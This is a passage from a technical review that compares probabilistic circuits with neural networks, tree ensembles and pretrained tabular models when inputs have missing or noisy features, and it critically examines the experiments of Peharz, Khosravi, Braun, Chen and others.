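For the missing-pixel test, Peharz and colleagues trained the circuit with the best validation accuracy for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data) at various values of λ. They then deleted a random share of the pixels from each MNIST test digit, from none up to 99%, choosing different pixels for each digit. The circuits summed out the deleted pixels. For the perceptron, they set the deleted pixels to zero and scaled up the rest, as in dropout.

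The circuit trained with λ = 0.2 started at 97.58%, about 0.6 points below the best circuit, and lost accuracy slowly as pixels disappeared. Once more than 60% were missing, it was far more accurate than the perceptron. The purely discriminative circuit did about as badly as the perceptron.

This last result is the most informative because the discriminative circuit has the same graph as the generatively trained one and sums out missing pixels just as exactly. It differs only in its training, which didn't require it to learn how pixels depend on each other. So the gain requires generative training as well as the circuit's form. The experiment didn't test whether a different generative model, with approximate sums, would have done as well.

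The perceptron was also a fairly weak baseline. Missing pixels were set to zero, which the network processes like any observed value, and scaling up the other pixels corrects only the average size of the signal. The highest input dropout rate in the search was 75%, so no perceptron had trained on images as sparse as the sparsest test images, which kept about eight pixels. Peharz and colleagues didn't try a perceptron trained across the full range of missing-pixel rates, or one with a separate model to fill in the missing pixels. Filling them in might have worked well, because even with 60% of the pixels missing at random, most missing pixels still have a visible neighbour of similar brightness.

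Random deletion also suits the circuit, because the pixels are then missing at random, as plain summing out requires.

### Was the circuit calibrated?

Peharz and colleagues write that their circuits maintain "well-calibrated uncertainties", and the 2019 paper repeats the phrase. The 2018 paper reports no expected calibration error or other comparison of confidence with accuracy, even for inputs with missing pixels, where calibration would matter most. It does report cross-entropy, which depends on both calibration and how well the model separates the classes. The circuits had slightly better cross-entropy than the perceptrons on MNIST and worse cross-entropy on the other two datasets.

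Peharz and colleagues tested whether the input likelihood p(x) could distinguish MNIST digits from other images. They gave the λ = 0.2 circuit, trained on MNIST, digits from SVHN (photographed house numbers) and SEMEION (another collection of handwritten digits), converted to the same format. Histograms of log p(x) clearly separated both sets from the MNIST test digits. As a check, they applied the same calculation to the perceptron's outputs and called the result a "mock-likelihood". Its histograms overlapped heavily, so the circuit's signal doesn't come merely from adding up class scores.

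The circuit fixes every variance at 1, so log p(x) for a 784-pixel picture cannot exceed about −720, and it falls with the squared distance between the picture and the patterns stored in the circuit. SVHN is easy to tell apart from MNIST because a photograph with a grey background is far from anything in MNIST, where most pixels are black. SEMEION is harder to tell apart, and because its pictures are real digits, a low p(x) indicates a change of source but does not show that the predicted class is wrong.

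Peharz and colleagues also looked at individual test digits with very low or very high likelihood. The low-likelihood digits looked odd, and two of the misclassified ones were unreadable to people. Some of the misclassified digits with high likelihood were ambiguous, such as 2s that resemble 7s. A threshold on p(x) would not reject these, because they look like normal digits and only their class is uncertain. The evidence is histograms and a few dozen pictures, without detection rates. Later tests on corrupted images found overconfident circuits.

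### Autoencoding circuits

*Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to autoencoders, which are closer to current neural models. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the embedding. The encoder is normally a neural network, so it needs a value for every pixel.

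Braun and colleagues replace the neural encoder with a circuit that represents the joint distribution of the pixels and the embedding. To encode a picture, they sum out the missing pixels and draw an embedding from its exact distribution given the visible ones. The decoder is still a neural network, and it always receives a complete embedding.

Drawing a sample means choosing one child at each sum node, which gives no useful gradient for training. Braun and colleagues therefore use the SIMPLE estimator, which makes a discrete choice in the forward pass and passes gradients back through the choice probabilities. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of the reconstruction error, a penalty that keeps the embeddings close to a standard Gaussian, and the negative joint log-likelihood of image and embedding.

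Braun and colleagues tested reconstruction at 20 levels of random deletion, from 0 to 95%. On MNIST, the average error was 5.07 for the circuit and 35.38 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard neural model, which was trained on complete images and given zeros for missing pixels. MIWAE, a VAE designed for missing data and trained with half the pixels missing, is a fairer comparison, and its error was 9.16. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors were 20.65 for the circuit, 55.81 for the VAE and 32.80 for MIWAE. All three models used the same decoder design, so the difference comes from the encoder. On 20 tables of yes-or-no data, the circuit did best on 18 by their count, though often by only a few percent.

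The likelihood term has the same effect as the generative part of the 2018 objective. When Braun and colleagues removed it, the error on complete MNIST digits rose from 4.13 to 7.45, but the average error with missing pixels rose from 5.06 to 19.87. Here too, the circuit's form gave little protection against missing pixels unless training also fitted the distribution of the inputs.

Because MIWAE had trained only on images with scattered missing pixels, it ranked below the ordinary VAE by reconstruction error on seven of the nine patterns in which whole bands or blocks were missing. The circuit ranked first on all nine, although it had not trained on any of them.

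The classification results are more mixed. Braun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. The table compares a VAE with a circuit trained only on images generated by that VAE, a procedure called distillation. The columns for missing pixels average over the same 20 levels of deletion.

| Dataset | VAE, complete | Circuit, complete | VAE, pixels missing | Circuit, pixels missing |
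|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.12% | 90.39% | 27.49% | 87.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.02% | 81.04% | 30.30% | 79.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.14% | 38.62% | 33.53% | 37.66% |
| SVHN | 56.92% | 23.98% | 36.38% | 22.93% |

On MNIST, the circuit is about six points less accurate than the VAE on complete digits but 60 points more accurate when pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, it is more than eight points less accurate on complete images and about four points more accurate when pixels are missing. On SVHN, the VAE is more accurate even with missing pixels. The circuit's accuracy falls by only a point there because its embeddings contained little information about the digit even when the image was complete, so a small drop in accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness.

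Braun and colleagues test stronger neural networks than the 2018 perceptron, but they discuss masked autoencoders without testing them. This gap matters because masked autoencoders train by reconstructing images from a few visible patches, so they are built for incomplete inputs.

### Irregular time series

Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, work with data in which gaps are normal. For example, hospital staff may record a patient's pulse every few minutes and a blood value twice a day. A forecaster has to predict several such series, called channels, at arbitrary future times.

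Their model, CircuITS, instead uses a circuit to model the future values. A neural network with attention takes whatever measurements exist as input, so nothing has to be summed out, and sets the circuit's weights and input distributions. For each channel, the network produces two to four candidate distributions, each of which might describe one possible course for the patient. The circuit adds one channel at a time. With three candidates, it multiplies each of the three components built so far by each of the new channel's three candidates, and three sum nodes mix the nine products into three components. Without this mixing, 100 channels would need 3¹⁰⁰ components.

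Exact marginals make the forecasts consistent, meaning that the prediction for one value doesn't change when the user also asks about another. ProFITi, a leading neural forecaster, lacks this property. Consistency also requires that the circuit's weights depend only on the patient's history, not on which values the user asks about. Klötergens and colleagues confirmed this with a variant whose weights did depend on the requested values. Its predictions for the same value, requested alone and together with others, differed by up to 5.5 times what sampling noise would explain. For CircuITS, the differences were no larger than the noise.

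They compared the models on five datasets (three from hospitals, one on climate and one on human movement), with four forecasting ranges each. The main measure was the negative log-likelihood of all predicted values together, divided by their number, where lower is better. CircuITS scored best in 18 of the 20 settings and ProFITi in the other two, both on the PhysioNet 2012 hospital data. When the models predicted the last 12 of 48 hours on MIMIC-IV, a large set of intensive-care records, CircuITS scored −1.20, ProFITi scored −0.51, and MOSES, an earlier consistent model, scored −0.52.

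The circuit accounts for only part of this lead, and much of the rest evidently comes from the model's flexible input distributions and its encoder. Without the mixing of components, the channels are independent given the history, but the model still scored −0.89 on MIMIC-IV, well ahead of both rivals. This reduced model also beat them on two of the other three datasets in this test.

CircuITS does less well on other measures, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the predicted distribution of a single value lies from the observed value. It had the best CRPS in 13 of 20 settings. On the climate data, with half of each series to predict, it had by far the best likelihood of the four models tested but the worst CRPS, 0.513 against 0.239 for MOSES. A model can score well on likelihood and badly on CRPS if its predicted distribution peaks sharply at the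 right value but occasionally produces samples far from it.

Klötergens and colleagues write that CircuITS improves calibration, but, like the 2018 paper, they don't measure calibration separately. CRPS and likelihood reflect calibration and sharpness together, and the proven guarantee covers only consistency.

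## Using a circuit to average a fixed classifier over missing features

Training one circuit to model both the inputs and the class usually costs some accuracy on complete inputs. One way around this is to divide the work: an existing classifier f stays as it is, and a circuit models only the features. When some features are missing, the user averages the classifier's output over their possible values m, weighted by how probable the circuit makes them given the observed values o:

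E(o) = Σₘ f(o, m) p(m | o)

Khosravi and colleagues call this the expected prediction. When no features are missing, it equals f(x), so accuracy on complete inputs doesn't change. When some are missing, it equals the true class probability if f and p are both correct and the values are missing at random.

### Why filling in the mean gives a different answer

Mean filling ignores what the observed features reveal about the missing ones. Even filling in the correct mean given the observed values can produce the wrong prediction. Logistic regression sums weighted features to get the log-odds z, then returns the probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that z is −1 when a missing feature is 0 and 5 when it is 1, and that the feature is 1 in a quarter of such cases. The classifier would return 0.269 three times out of four and 0.993 the fourth time, so the expected prediction is 0.45. Filling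 in the feature's mean of 0.25 instead gives z = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, which picks the wrong class. This happens because σ flattens out, so a log-odds of 5 raises the average of z a lot, but its probability cannot exceed 1.

Mean filling and averaging over the missing features give the same result for a linear function of independent features. For logistic regression, Khosravi and colleagues show that if every possible completion favours the same class, mean filling gives that class too high a probability, so the prediction is overconfident.

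### How hard the average is to compute

A circuit can sum out its own variables in one pass, but an expected prediction multiplies each term of the sum by the classifier's output. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected prediction is NP-hard even for a logistic regression with a naive Bayes model of the features, although each is easy to evaluate separately. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) strengthens this result to #P-hardness, even when the features are independent and uniformly distributed, which is a special case of naive Bayes.

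#P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. It is also at least as hard as the corresponding yes-or-no questions in NP, since anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether there are any.

Multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by a huge number makes its output almost exactly 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. Its average over all inputs is then almost exactly the share of inputs with a positive z. Finding that share means counting how many combinations of the weights add up to more than a threshold.

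These results concern exact answers in the worst case. A user who can accept a small error can draw 1,000 completions of the missing features from the circuit and average f over them, with a standard error of at most 0.016. This works for any classifier, including a large neural network, but it needs 1,000 evaluations per input. The exact methods below are therefore useful only if they improve on this approximation, which is already fairly good.

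### A naive Bayes model that agrees with the classifier

The first solution from Khosravi and colleagues avoids the hard problem by choosing the feature model to suit the classifier. Every naive Bayes model gives the same class probabilities on complete inputs as exactly one logistic regression. However, infinitely many naive Bayes models agree with a given logistic regression, because with n yes-or-no features and two classes, naive Bayes has 2n + 1 parameters and logistic regression has n + 1.

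Khosravi and colleagues give an example with two features in which two naive Bayes models match the same logistic regression up to rounding but differ once a feature is missing. When both features are 1, both models give a probability of about 0.70 for the positive class. If X₁ is missing and X₂ is 1, the first model gives 0.47 and the second gives 0.35. Predictions on complete inputs can't determine which model is right, so the method picks the one that makes the observed feature data most probable among all those that match the classifier. Finding this model is a geometric program, a type of optimisation problem that becomes convex after a change of variables, so a solver can find the global optimum. The chosen model then sums out missing features in linear time. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which covers arbitrary pairs of classifier and feature model.

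Khosravi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three tabular datasets, deleting features completely at random. The tabular datasets cover forest types (581,000 rows), incomes from the Adult census data (49,000) and DNA sequences (3,000). The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes by size. "Best fill" is the best of four simple imputations, which replace each missing value with the feature's minimum, maximum, mean or median.

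| Features missing | Forest: best fill | Forest: naive Bayes | Adult: best fill | Adult: naive Bayes | DNA: best fill | DNA: naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.0 | 66.1 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| 40% | 58.1 | 61.7 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| 60% | 52.2 | 56.9 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| 80% | 46.3 | 51.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 45.7 | 59.1 |

The gains on the DNA data are large, and the method also beat the simple fills on both image sets. It lost only on Adult with 80% missing. The second measure was cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions on the complete inputs and the predictions on the incomplete ones. This is a sensible test because the true expected prediction gives the lowest score on average. The naive Bayes model did best in most settings, but on the DNA data mean filling was slightly better at 60% missing, and both mean and median filling were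 better at 80%, even though they classified much worse.

The baselines were weak. Khosravi and colleagues tested multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which predicts each missing feature from the others in turn, only with 1% of features missing. It did about as well as mean filling, and they dropped it as too slow. They also compared the agreeing model with an ordinary naive Bayes model trained by maximum likelihood. On complete inputs, logistic regression was more accurate than the ordinary model on every dataset except the DNA sequences, but the agreeing model kept this advantage only until 40% of features were missing.

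Naive Bayes also limits how accurately the method can average over missing features. In the earlier example, one feature appears three times in the data. A logistic regression can give each copy a third of the weight and return the correct 0.8 when all three are 1. The naive Bayes model that matches it must treat the copies as independent weak signals, so when two are missing and the third is 1, it returns 0.61, as the recalibrated circuit did. A feature model that represented the copies as identical would fill in the two missing values as 1s, and the same classifier would then return 0.8.

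### Pairing two circuits

*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) allows a much richer feature model. It pairs a structured-decomposable circuit for the features with a second circuit for the predictions, and both circuits split the variables according to the same tree.

The second circuit, a regression circuit, predicts a number. Each node represents a logical condition and is active when the input meets it. Each branch into a sum node has a weight φ, which may be negative, and the circuit's output is the sum of the weights on the active branches. The regression circuit must also be deterministic. A logistic circuit is a regression circuit with σ applied to its output, which makes it a classifier.

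The algorithm works on pairs of nodes, n from the feature circuit and m from the regression circuit, that cover the same variables. For each pair it computes two quantities. Pr(n, m) is the probability under n that m is active. E(n, m) is the average output of m under n, with an output of 0 wherever m is inactive. For two sum nodes, where θᵢ are the mixing weights of the feature circuit,

E(n, m) = Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢ [E(i, j) + φⱼ Pr(i, j)]

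Determinism allows this step, because the output of m comes from a single active branch and the algorithm can add up the branches separately. For two product nodes with children n₁, n₂ and m₁, m₂,

E(n, m) = Pr(n₁, m₁) E(n₂, m₂) + Pr(n₂, m₂) E(n₁, m₁)

The shared tree makes this step possible because both products split their variables into the same two groups. The groups are independent under n, and the output of m is the sum of its children's outputs. The recursion ends at the input nodes, where both quantities are trivial to compute. If the algorithm stores each result, the total time grows at most with the product of the number of edges in each circuit.

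For example, suppose a model predicts a cost of 100 if X₁ and X₂ are both 1, and 20 otherwise. Let the features follow the earlier two-feature circuit with its class summed out, and let X₁ be 1 and X₂ be missing. Conditioning on X₁ gives component A a weight of 11/12 and component B a weight of 1/12. Under A, X₂ is 1 with probability 0.9, so the average cost is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. Under B, the average cost is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. The expected prediction is 11/12 × 92 + 1/12 × 28, or about 86.7. Filling in the most common value of X₂ would give 100.

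Without a shared tree, the problem is #P-hard again. The proof gives each variable of a logical formula one copy for each clause it appears in. One circuit checks that the copies agree, and the other checks the clauses. Each circuit is small if it can use its own variable order, but averaging one over the other would count the formula's solutions.

Classification is hard for a different reason. A regression circuit outputs a sum, so its average is the sum of the averages of its parts. A logistic circuit applies the sigmoid σ to the sum, and σ(a + b) does not split into a contribution from a and one from b. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the exact average is NP-hard for logistic circuits, even with a shared tree.

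They approximate it with a Taylor series. The same kind of recursion also gives exact averages of the squared output, the cubed output and so on. If μ is the average log-odds and V is their variance, then

E[σ(z)] ≈ σ(μ) + ½ σ″(μ) V + …

In the logistic example above, μ is 0.5 and V is 6.75. The terms shown give 0.43, close to the correct 0.45. More terms don't always help, because with μ near 0 the series converges only for log-odds within about 3 of μ. The classification experiments used only the first-order version, in which the linear term averages to zero and leaves σ(μ). In the example, σ(μ) is 0.62, the same result as filling in the correct conditional mean. These experiments therefore test whether a better feature model helps, but not the correction for the flattening of σ.

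Khosravi and colleagues tested regression on four tables with 936 to 11,619 training rows, covering abalone age, F-16 aircraft control (two tables) and medical insurance costs. They tested classification on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a logistic circuit that reached 99.4% accuracy on complete MNIST digits. They tried ten missing rates and repeated each ten times. Overall, the expected prediction had a lower error on the tables than filling the gaps with means, medians or MICE, and an approximation of it was more accurate on the images than the competing filling methods.

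They also filled the gaps with the feature circuit's single most probable completion. This did very well on the image sets, so the benefit there probably comes more from having a good model of the features than from averaging over it. On the largest table, the feature circuit took 2,105 seconds to train. Prediction then took 31 seconds, compared with 364 for MICE and 994 for averaging over random samples. On the insurance table, MICE was slightly faster, at 11 seconds compared with 13.

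Expected predictions also let users query a model about whole groups by treating every feature that doesn't define the group as missing. The average predicted insurance cost was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers. For female smokers with one child, it was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest, but the data included only four and three such people, respectively. The averages are exact for the two circuits, but with so few matching people, the two regional averages rest largely on patterns that the feature circuit learned from everyone else.

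### Decision trees

For decision trees the exact calculation needs much less. A tree sends each input to one leaf ℓ, which holds a prediction θ_ℓ, and an input reaches that leaf if it has the feature values along the path from the top. The expected prediction is therefore

E(o) = Σ_ℓ θ_ℓ p(path_ℓ | o)

Each probability in the sum is a conditional query. Khosravi and colleagues showed in 2020 that any smooth and decomposable circuit can compute these probabilities without a shared variable tree. The cost model above is also a small decision tree. When X₁ = 1, an input reaches the leaf for 100 with probability 5/6 and a leaf for 20 with probability 1/6, so the average is again 86.7.

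The result covers classification trees whose leaves store class probabilities, and it extends to forests that add or average the trees' outputs. It doesn't cover boosted classifiers that add log-odds and then apply σ, which have the same problem as logistic circuits.

In a small experiment using only the insurance table, Khosravi and colleagues deleted 10% to 90% of the features completely at random, ten times at each rate. They trained five trees on complete data with XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees. The expected prediction had a lower error than median filling and XGBoost's own treatment of missing values. XGBoost's treatment was a weak baseline here because it learns which branch to take for a missing value from gaps in the training data. This training data had no gaps, so XGBoost always took the first branch.

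When the training data also had missing values, XGBoost's way of handling them did as well as the expected prediction with up to 40% of values missing. Both did clearly worse than a third method, which keeps the tree's splits but replaces each leaf's value with an average of the training targets, weighted by how likely each incomplete row is to belong in that leaf.

### Neural models that accept missing values

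Since these experiments, neural networks have become much better at small tables. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the remaining labels in one pass, without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, TabPFN has handled missing values since version 2, and models of this type now outperform boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables.

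A brief search found no study that compares circuits with these models on classification with missing features. The closest is *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026), which covers 29 datasets but deletes no features. Its 24 small datasets have at most 2,000 rows each and were selected to have no missing values. The table gives averages over the middle half of those datasets. TabICL and TabFM are the same type of model as TabPFN.

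| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic circuit | 78.4% | 0.078 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.2% | 0.146 |
| XGBoost | 84.0% | 0.056 |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.4% | 0.047 |
| TabICL | 87.4% | 0.044 |
| TabFM | 88.1% | 0.042 |

On small tables, the circuit was the least accurate of the six methods and worse calibrated than all but the perceptron, which had little protection against overfitting. On five larger tables, with 12,000 to 102,000 rows, it came much closer, with an accuracy of 84.7% against 85.3% for TabPFN and 86.7% for TabFM. Its calibration error of 0.013 was about the same as theirs. d'Hondt and colleagues trained the circuit only to fit the joint distribution, which tends to hurt classification, and they didn't tune any method to individual datasets.

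They also combined separate models, using one to classify rows and another to generate realistic new ones. At low computing budgets, the best combination was XGBoost as the classifier and a circuit as the generator, which scored higher than the circuit alone on both small and large tables. Expected predictions also pair a classifier with a circuit, although the study didn't use the circuit to average XGBoost over missing features.

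Two other benchmarks cover missing values more directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *One Table, Many Queries* that pretrained models were strong at prediction and at recovering missing numerical values, but still needed to improve on categorical ones. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduces MissBench, which has 42 datasets and 11 patterns of missing values. In nine of the patterns the values are not missing at random, so neither plain summing out nor an expected prediction would be reliable there.

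Models like TabPFN can also avoid averaging. If a test row lacks three columns, the user can remove those columns from the labelled rows and predict from the rest. This estimates p(y | o) directly, with no retraining and no model of the missing features. However, it takes a new pass over the table for each pattern of missing values, and the predictions for different patterns are not guaranteed to fit a single joint distribution. Expected predictions are guaranteed to fit one when computed exactly, and they let the user keep an existing classifier. Given the results on complete tables, though, a circuit would probably have trouble matching the accuracy of these models on small tables with missing values.

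## Shapes in noisy images: circuits with background knowledge against convolutional networks

The circuits in the earlier experiments learned from data how their inputs depend on one another. Someone who knows how the inputs arise can instead describe this as a Bayesian network and turn it into a circuit. Chen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Supervised Learning with Background Knowledge* (2020), tested how much this helps with noisy images. In their tests, some pixels have the wrong colour and are not marked as wrong, but none are missing.

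Both tasks use black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. In one, the image contains a black rectangle, and the classifier predicts its position, its size, or whether it is tall or wide. The noise whitens a few of the rectangle's pixels, adds smaller black rectangles elsewhere and blackens some single pixels. In the other task, the classifier must recognise a digit made of seven segments, as on a pocket calculator. The digit is seven pixels high and four wide and can be anywhere in the image, and the noise turns white pixels black.

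### A model of how the images arise

A Bayesian network gives each variable a table of probabilities for every setting of its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of the tables. The rectangle model starts with the row and column of the rectangle's top left corner. The height depends on that row and the width on that column. A yes-or-no variable for each row and each column of the image records whether the rectangle crosses it. A pixel belongs to the rectangle if the variables for its row and column are both yes, and a last table gives the chance that noise changes the pixel's colour.

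Two kinds of background knowledge fix some of these probabilities in advance. Logical constraints rule out combinations of values. For example, a rectangle that starts in row 3 can be at most 8 pixels high, so a height of 9 has probability 0. Functional dependencies determine a variable completely from other variables. Row i is on exactly when row ≤ i < row + height, so its probability table contains only zeros and ones.

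The digit model combines seven rectangle models, one per segment. The digit determines which segments are active, and a pixel is black if an active segment covers it or if noise turns it black.

Chen and colleagues compared three classifiers. The circuit with rules has the constraints and dependencies built in. The circuit without rules has the same graph of causes but learns the tables from data. The third classifier is a small convolutional network with two layers, of 8 and 16 filters, that apply each filter across the whole image.

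| | Circuit with rules | Circuit without rules | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters, rectangle shape | 136 | 5,220 | 1,642 |
| Learned parameters, digits | 275 | 48,141 | 2,802 |

Of the 136 parameters, 20 are for the position of the corner, 108 for the heights and widths that fit, and 8 for the noise. Training minimized cross-entropy for all three classifiers, so neither circuit had to fit the pixel distribution.

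### Compiling the network into a circuit

Take a Bayesian network in which A is the only cause of both B and C. Written out in full, its joint distribution has one term for every combination of values, and the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of variables. Compilation finds a more compact form:

Σₐ λₐ p(a) × [Σ_b λ_b p(b | a)] × [Σ_c λ_c p(c | a)]

The λs are the indicators from the two-feature example. For each value of A, a product node multiplies p(a) by a sum over B and a sum over C, and the root adds the results. The circuit is decomposable because B and C are in separate factors. It is also deterministic, since a complete input leaves only one value of A with a non-zero indicator. According to Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, determinism is useful here even if nobody wants the most probable completion, because it guarantees that a circuit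 exists whose parameters are the Bayesian network's own probabilities. A user can therefore fix some of them and train the rest.

The size of the circuit depends on the network's treewidth, which measures how densely its variables are connected. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) restates a 2003 result that the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the network's size if the treewidth stays constant. The shape models have a high treewidth because each row variable affects a whole row of pixels and each column variable affects a whole column. For digits in 16 by 16 images, the standard method would need a table with 2¹⁴⁰ entries.

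Darwiche (2020), in *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation*, avoids this by using the functional dependencies. Suppose that the value of X is a function of Y, so that the table f(x, y) contains only zeros and ones, and that X also appears in two other tables, g and h. Then

Σₓ f(x, y) g(x, z) h(x, w) = [Σₓ f(x, y) g(x, z)] × [Σₓ f(x, y) h(x, w)]

For each y, f is 1 for a single value of x, and both sides equal g times h at that value. Computing the left side requires a table over all four variables before summing out X, while the right side handles z and w separately. For the 16 by 16 digits, this shrinks the largest table from 2¹⁴⁰ entries to about 650,000.

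The method requires that X is some function of Y, but the user needn't specify which one, so Chen and colleagues also used it to compile the circuit without rules. However, training can leave that circuit with values of f between 0 and 1, and then the equation fails. For example, if f is ½ for both values of X, and g and h are 1 when X is 1 and 0 otherwise, the left side is ½ and the right side is ¼. Chen and colleagues therefore call this circuit an approximate compilation. The approximation may have contributed to its poor results, along with the missing knowledge.

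### Learning from few images

The table shows accuracy on digits with 10 noisy pixels in nearly every image. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Training images | Circuit with rules | Circuit without rules | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72.07% | 12.68% | 30.34% |
| 50 | 96.39% | 11.66% | 29.22% |
| 250 | 98.56% | 23.57% | 78.79% |
| 1,000 | 98.83% | 42.49% | 97.29% |
| 8,000 | 99.14% | 91.49% | 98.48% |

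Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for validation, so "50 images" means 40 for fitting the parameters, or about four per digit. With these, the circuit with rules reached 96.39%. The convolutional network needed between 500 and 1,000 images to do as well. When both had 8,000 images, the network was less than a point behind the circuit.

These figures are the best of five runs, which favors classifiers whose results vary a lot. With 25 images, the accuracy of the circuit with rules had a standard deviation of almost 25 points. In an earlier test of the digit model with 50 images, Darwiche found an average accuracy over 25 runs of 89.17% with rules and 12.26% without.

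Darwiche's earlier test is also a cleaner comparison of the two circuits, because each used a single noise table for all pixels. In the later study, the circuit with rules used a single table, but the parameter counts imply that the other circuit learned a separate table for each of the 100 pixels. The gap between the circuits was about as large in Darwiche's test. Chen and colleagues also report that the rules improved accuracy whether or not the pixels shared a table.

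On rectangles, the circuit with rules again needed far less data. With 25 images, it got the shape right 96.71% of the time, compared with 72.02% for the convolutional network and 50.64% for the circuit without rules, which is about what guessing would give. With 8,000 images, however, the circuit without rules predicted height best, at 99.15%, compared with 98.01% for the circuit with rules and 97.51% for the convolutional network. The circuit with rules probably did worse than the one without because it treats the noise in each pixel as independent, although the real noise includes whole rectangles. It has only eight noise parameters, so it can't adapt to this however much data it gets.

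### More noise than in training

Chen and colleagues then trained the classifiers on 2,000 digit images, nearly all with 8 noisy pixels, and varied the number of noisy pixels in the test images.

| Noisy pixels in testing | Circuit with rules | Circuit without rules | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00% | 48.21% | 100.00% |
| 8 | 99.38% | 65.61% | 98.74% |
| 12 | 98.40% | 48.23% | 96.46% |
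| 18 | 96.12% | 29.85% | 86.98% |

With 18 noisy pixels, the convolutional network made more than three times as many errors as the circuit with rules. The circuit without rules did worse on clean digits than on digits as noisy as its training data, so it had evidently fitted the noise along with the digits.

The circuit with rules holds up well because its choice of digit depends little on the exact noise rate. Noise never whitens a pixel in this task, so a digit is possible only if all the pixels it needs are black. Suppose an image fits both an 8 and a 0 in the same place, and the 8 needs two more black pixels than the 0. If the digit is a 0, noise must have blackened those two pixels. With equal priors and a noise rate of ε per background pixel, the odds are 1/ε² to 1 in favour of the 8, so the 8 is more likely at any noise rate below 1.

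The circuit's confidence does depend on the noise rate. If the circuit assumes 10% noise, it computes odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If the true rate is 20%, the odds should be 25 to 1, or 96%. So a circuit can keep its accuracy under heavier noise and still become overconfident. Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy, not how well calibrated any of the classifiers were.

The rectangle results follow the same pattern. At the highest noise level, the circuit with rules predicted height with 96.56% accuracy, compared with about 88% for the other two classifiers. The circuit also needed few noisy training examples. When only 10% of the 2,000 training images were noisy but 80% of the test images were, it predicted height with 97.38% accuracy, compared with 74.88% for both of the others.

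### A different kind of noise

In the last test, the noise consisted of pairs of adjacent black pixels. The pairs were horizontal in training and vertical in testing, or the other way round.

| Task | Noise in training → testing | Circuit with rules | Circuit without rules | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle shape | horizontal → vertical | 99.81% | 89.95% | 66.60% |
| Rectangle shape | vertical → horizontal | 99.82% | 88.16% | 83.52% |
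| Rectangle height | horizontal → vertical | 99.06% | 86.68% | 67.83% |
| Rectangle height | vertical → horizontal | 100.00% | 86.38% | 46.83% |
| Digit | horizontal → vertical | 97.25% | 74.03% | 90.16% |
| Digit | vertical → horizontal | 98.97% | 70.55% | 81.16% |

The noise table in the circuit with rules gives only the chance that a single pixel is black, depending on whether the pixel belongs to the shape. It can't represent pairs of pixels, so horizontal and vertical noise lead to much the same parameters. The convolutional network's filters cover patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so it can learn to discount horizontal pairs, which helps in training but not with vertical pairs. The circuit is more robust in this case because its noise model is too simple to capture the misleading pattern.

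The circuit without rules also treats pixels as independent once their causes are fixed, which may be why it beat the convolutional network on rectangles here. It still lost to the network on digits, by 16 points in one direction and 11 in the other.

Chen and colleagues don't report the classifiers' accuracy when the pairs had the same direction in training and testing, so the table doesn't show exactly how much accuracy each one lost. But a convolutional network trained on the same number of images with the ordinary noise predicted height with about 93% accuracy, so a fall to 46.83% is probably due mostly to the change of direction.

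Much larger networks have had the same weakness. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained 50-layer networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. Networks trained on eight kinds of distortion handled all eight well but scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of training. Guessing would score 6%, and networks trained on that noise scored above 70%.

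When the user can anticipate the noise, adding it to the training data may therefore be a simple remedy. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as little as 5% of the training images sharply reduced loss on noisy photographs. Chen and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network trained on both horizontal and vertical pairs.

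### Where the advantage comes from

The circuit without rules did worse than the convolutional network in every digit test and most rectangle tests, so the circuit form alone doesn't explain the results. Most of the advantage of the circuit with rules comes from a correct model of how the shapes appear in the images. In the tests of random circuits with missing pixels, the advantage came from generative training. Here both circuits were trained only to predict the class, but the rules supplied information that the circuit would otherwise have had to learn through generative training.

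The rules also described the shapes exactly, because the same rules generated the test images. Such accuracy is realistic for a machine whose design is known, but nobody can write comparable rules for photographs of cats. Chen and colleagues list the difficulty of obtaining accurate models as one of two main barriers to the method, and they didn't test what happens if the rules are slightly wrong. Errors could be serious, since no amount of data can raise a probability that the user has fixed at zero.

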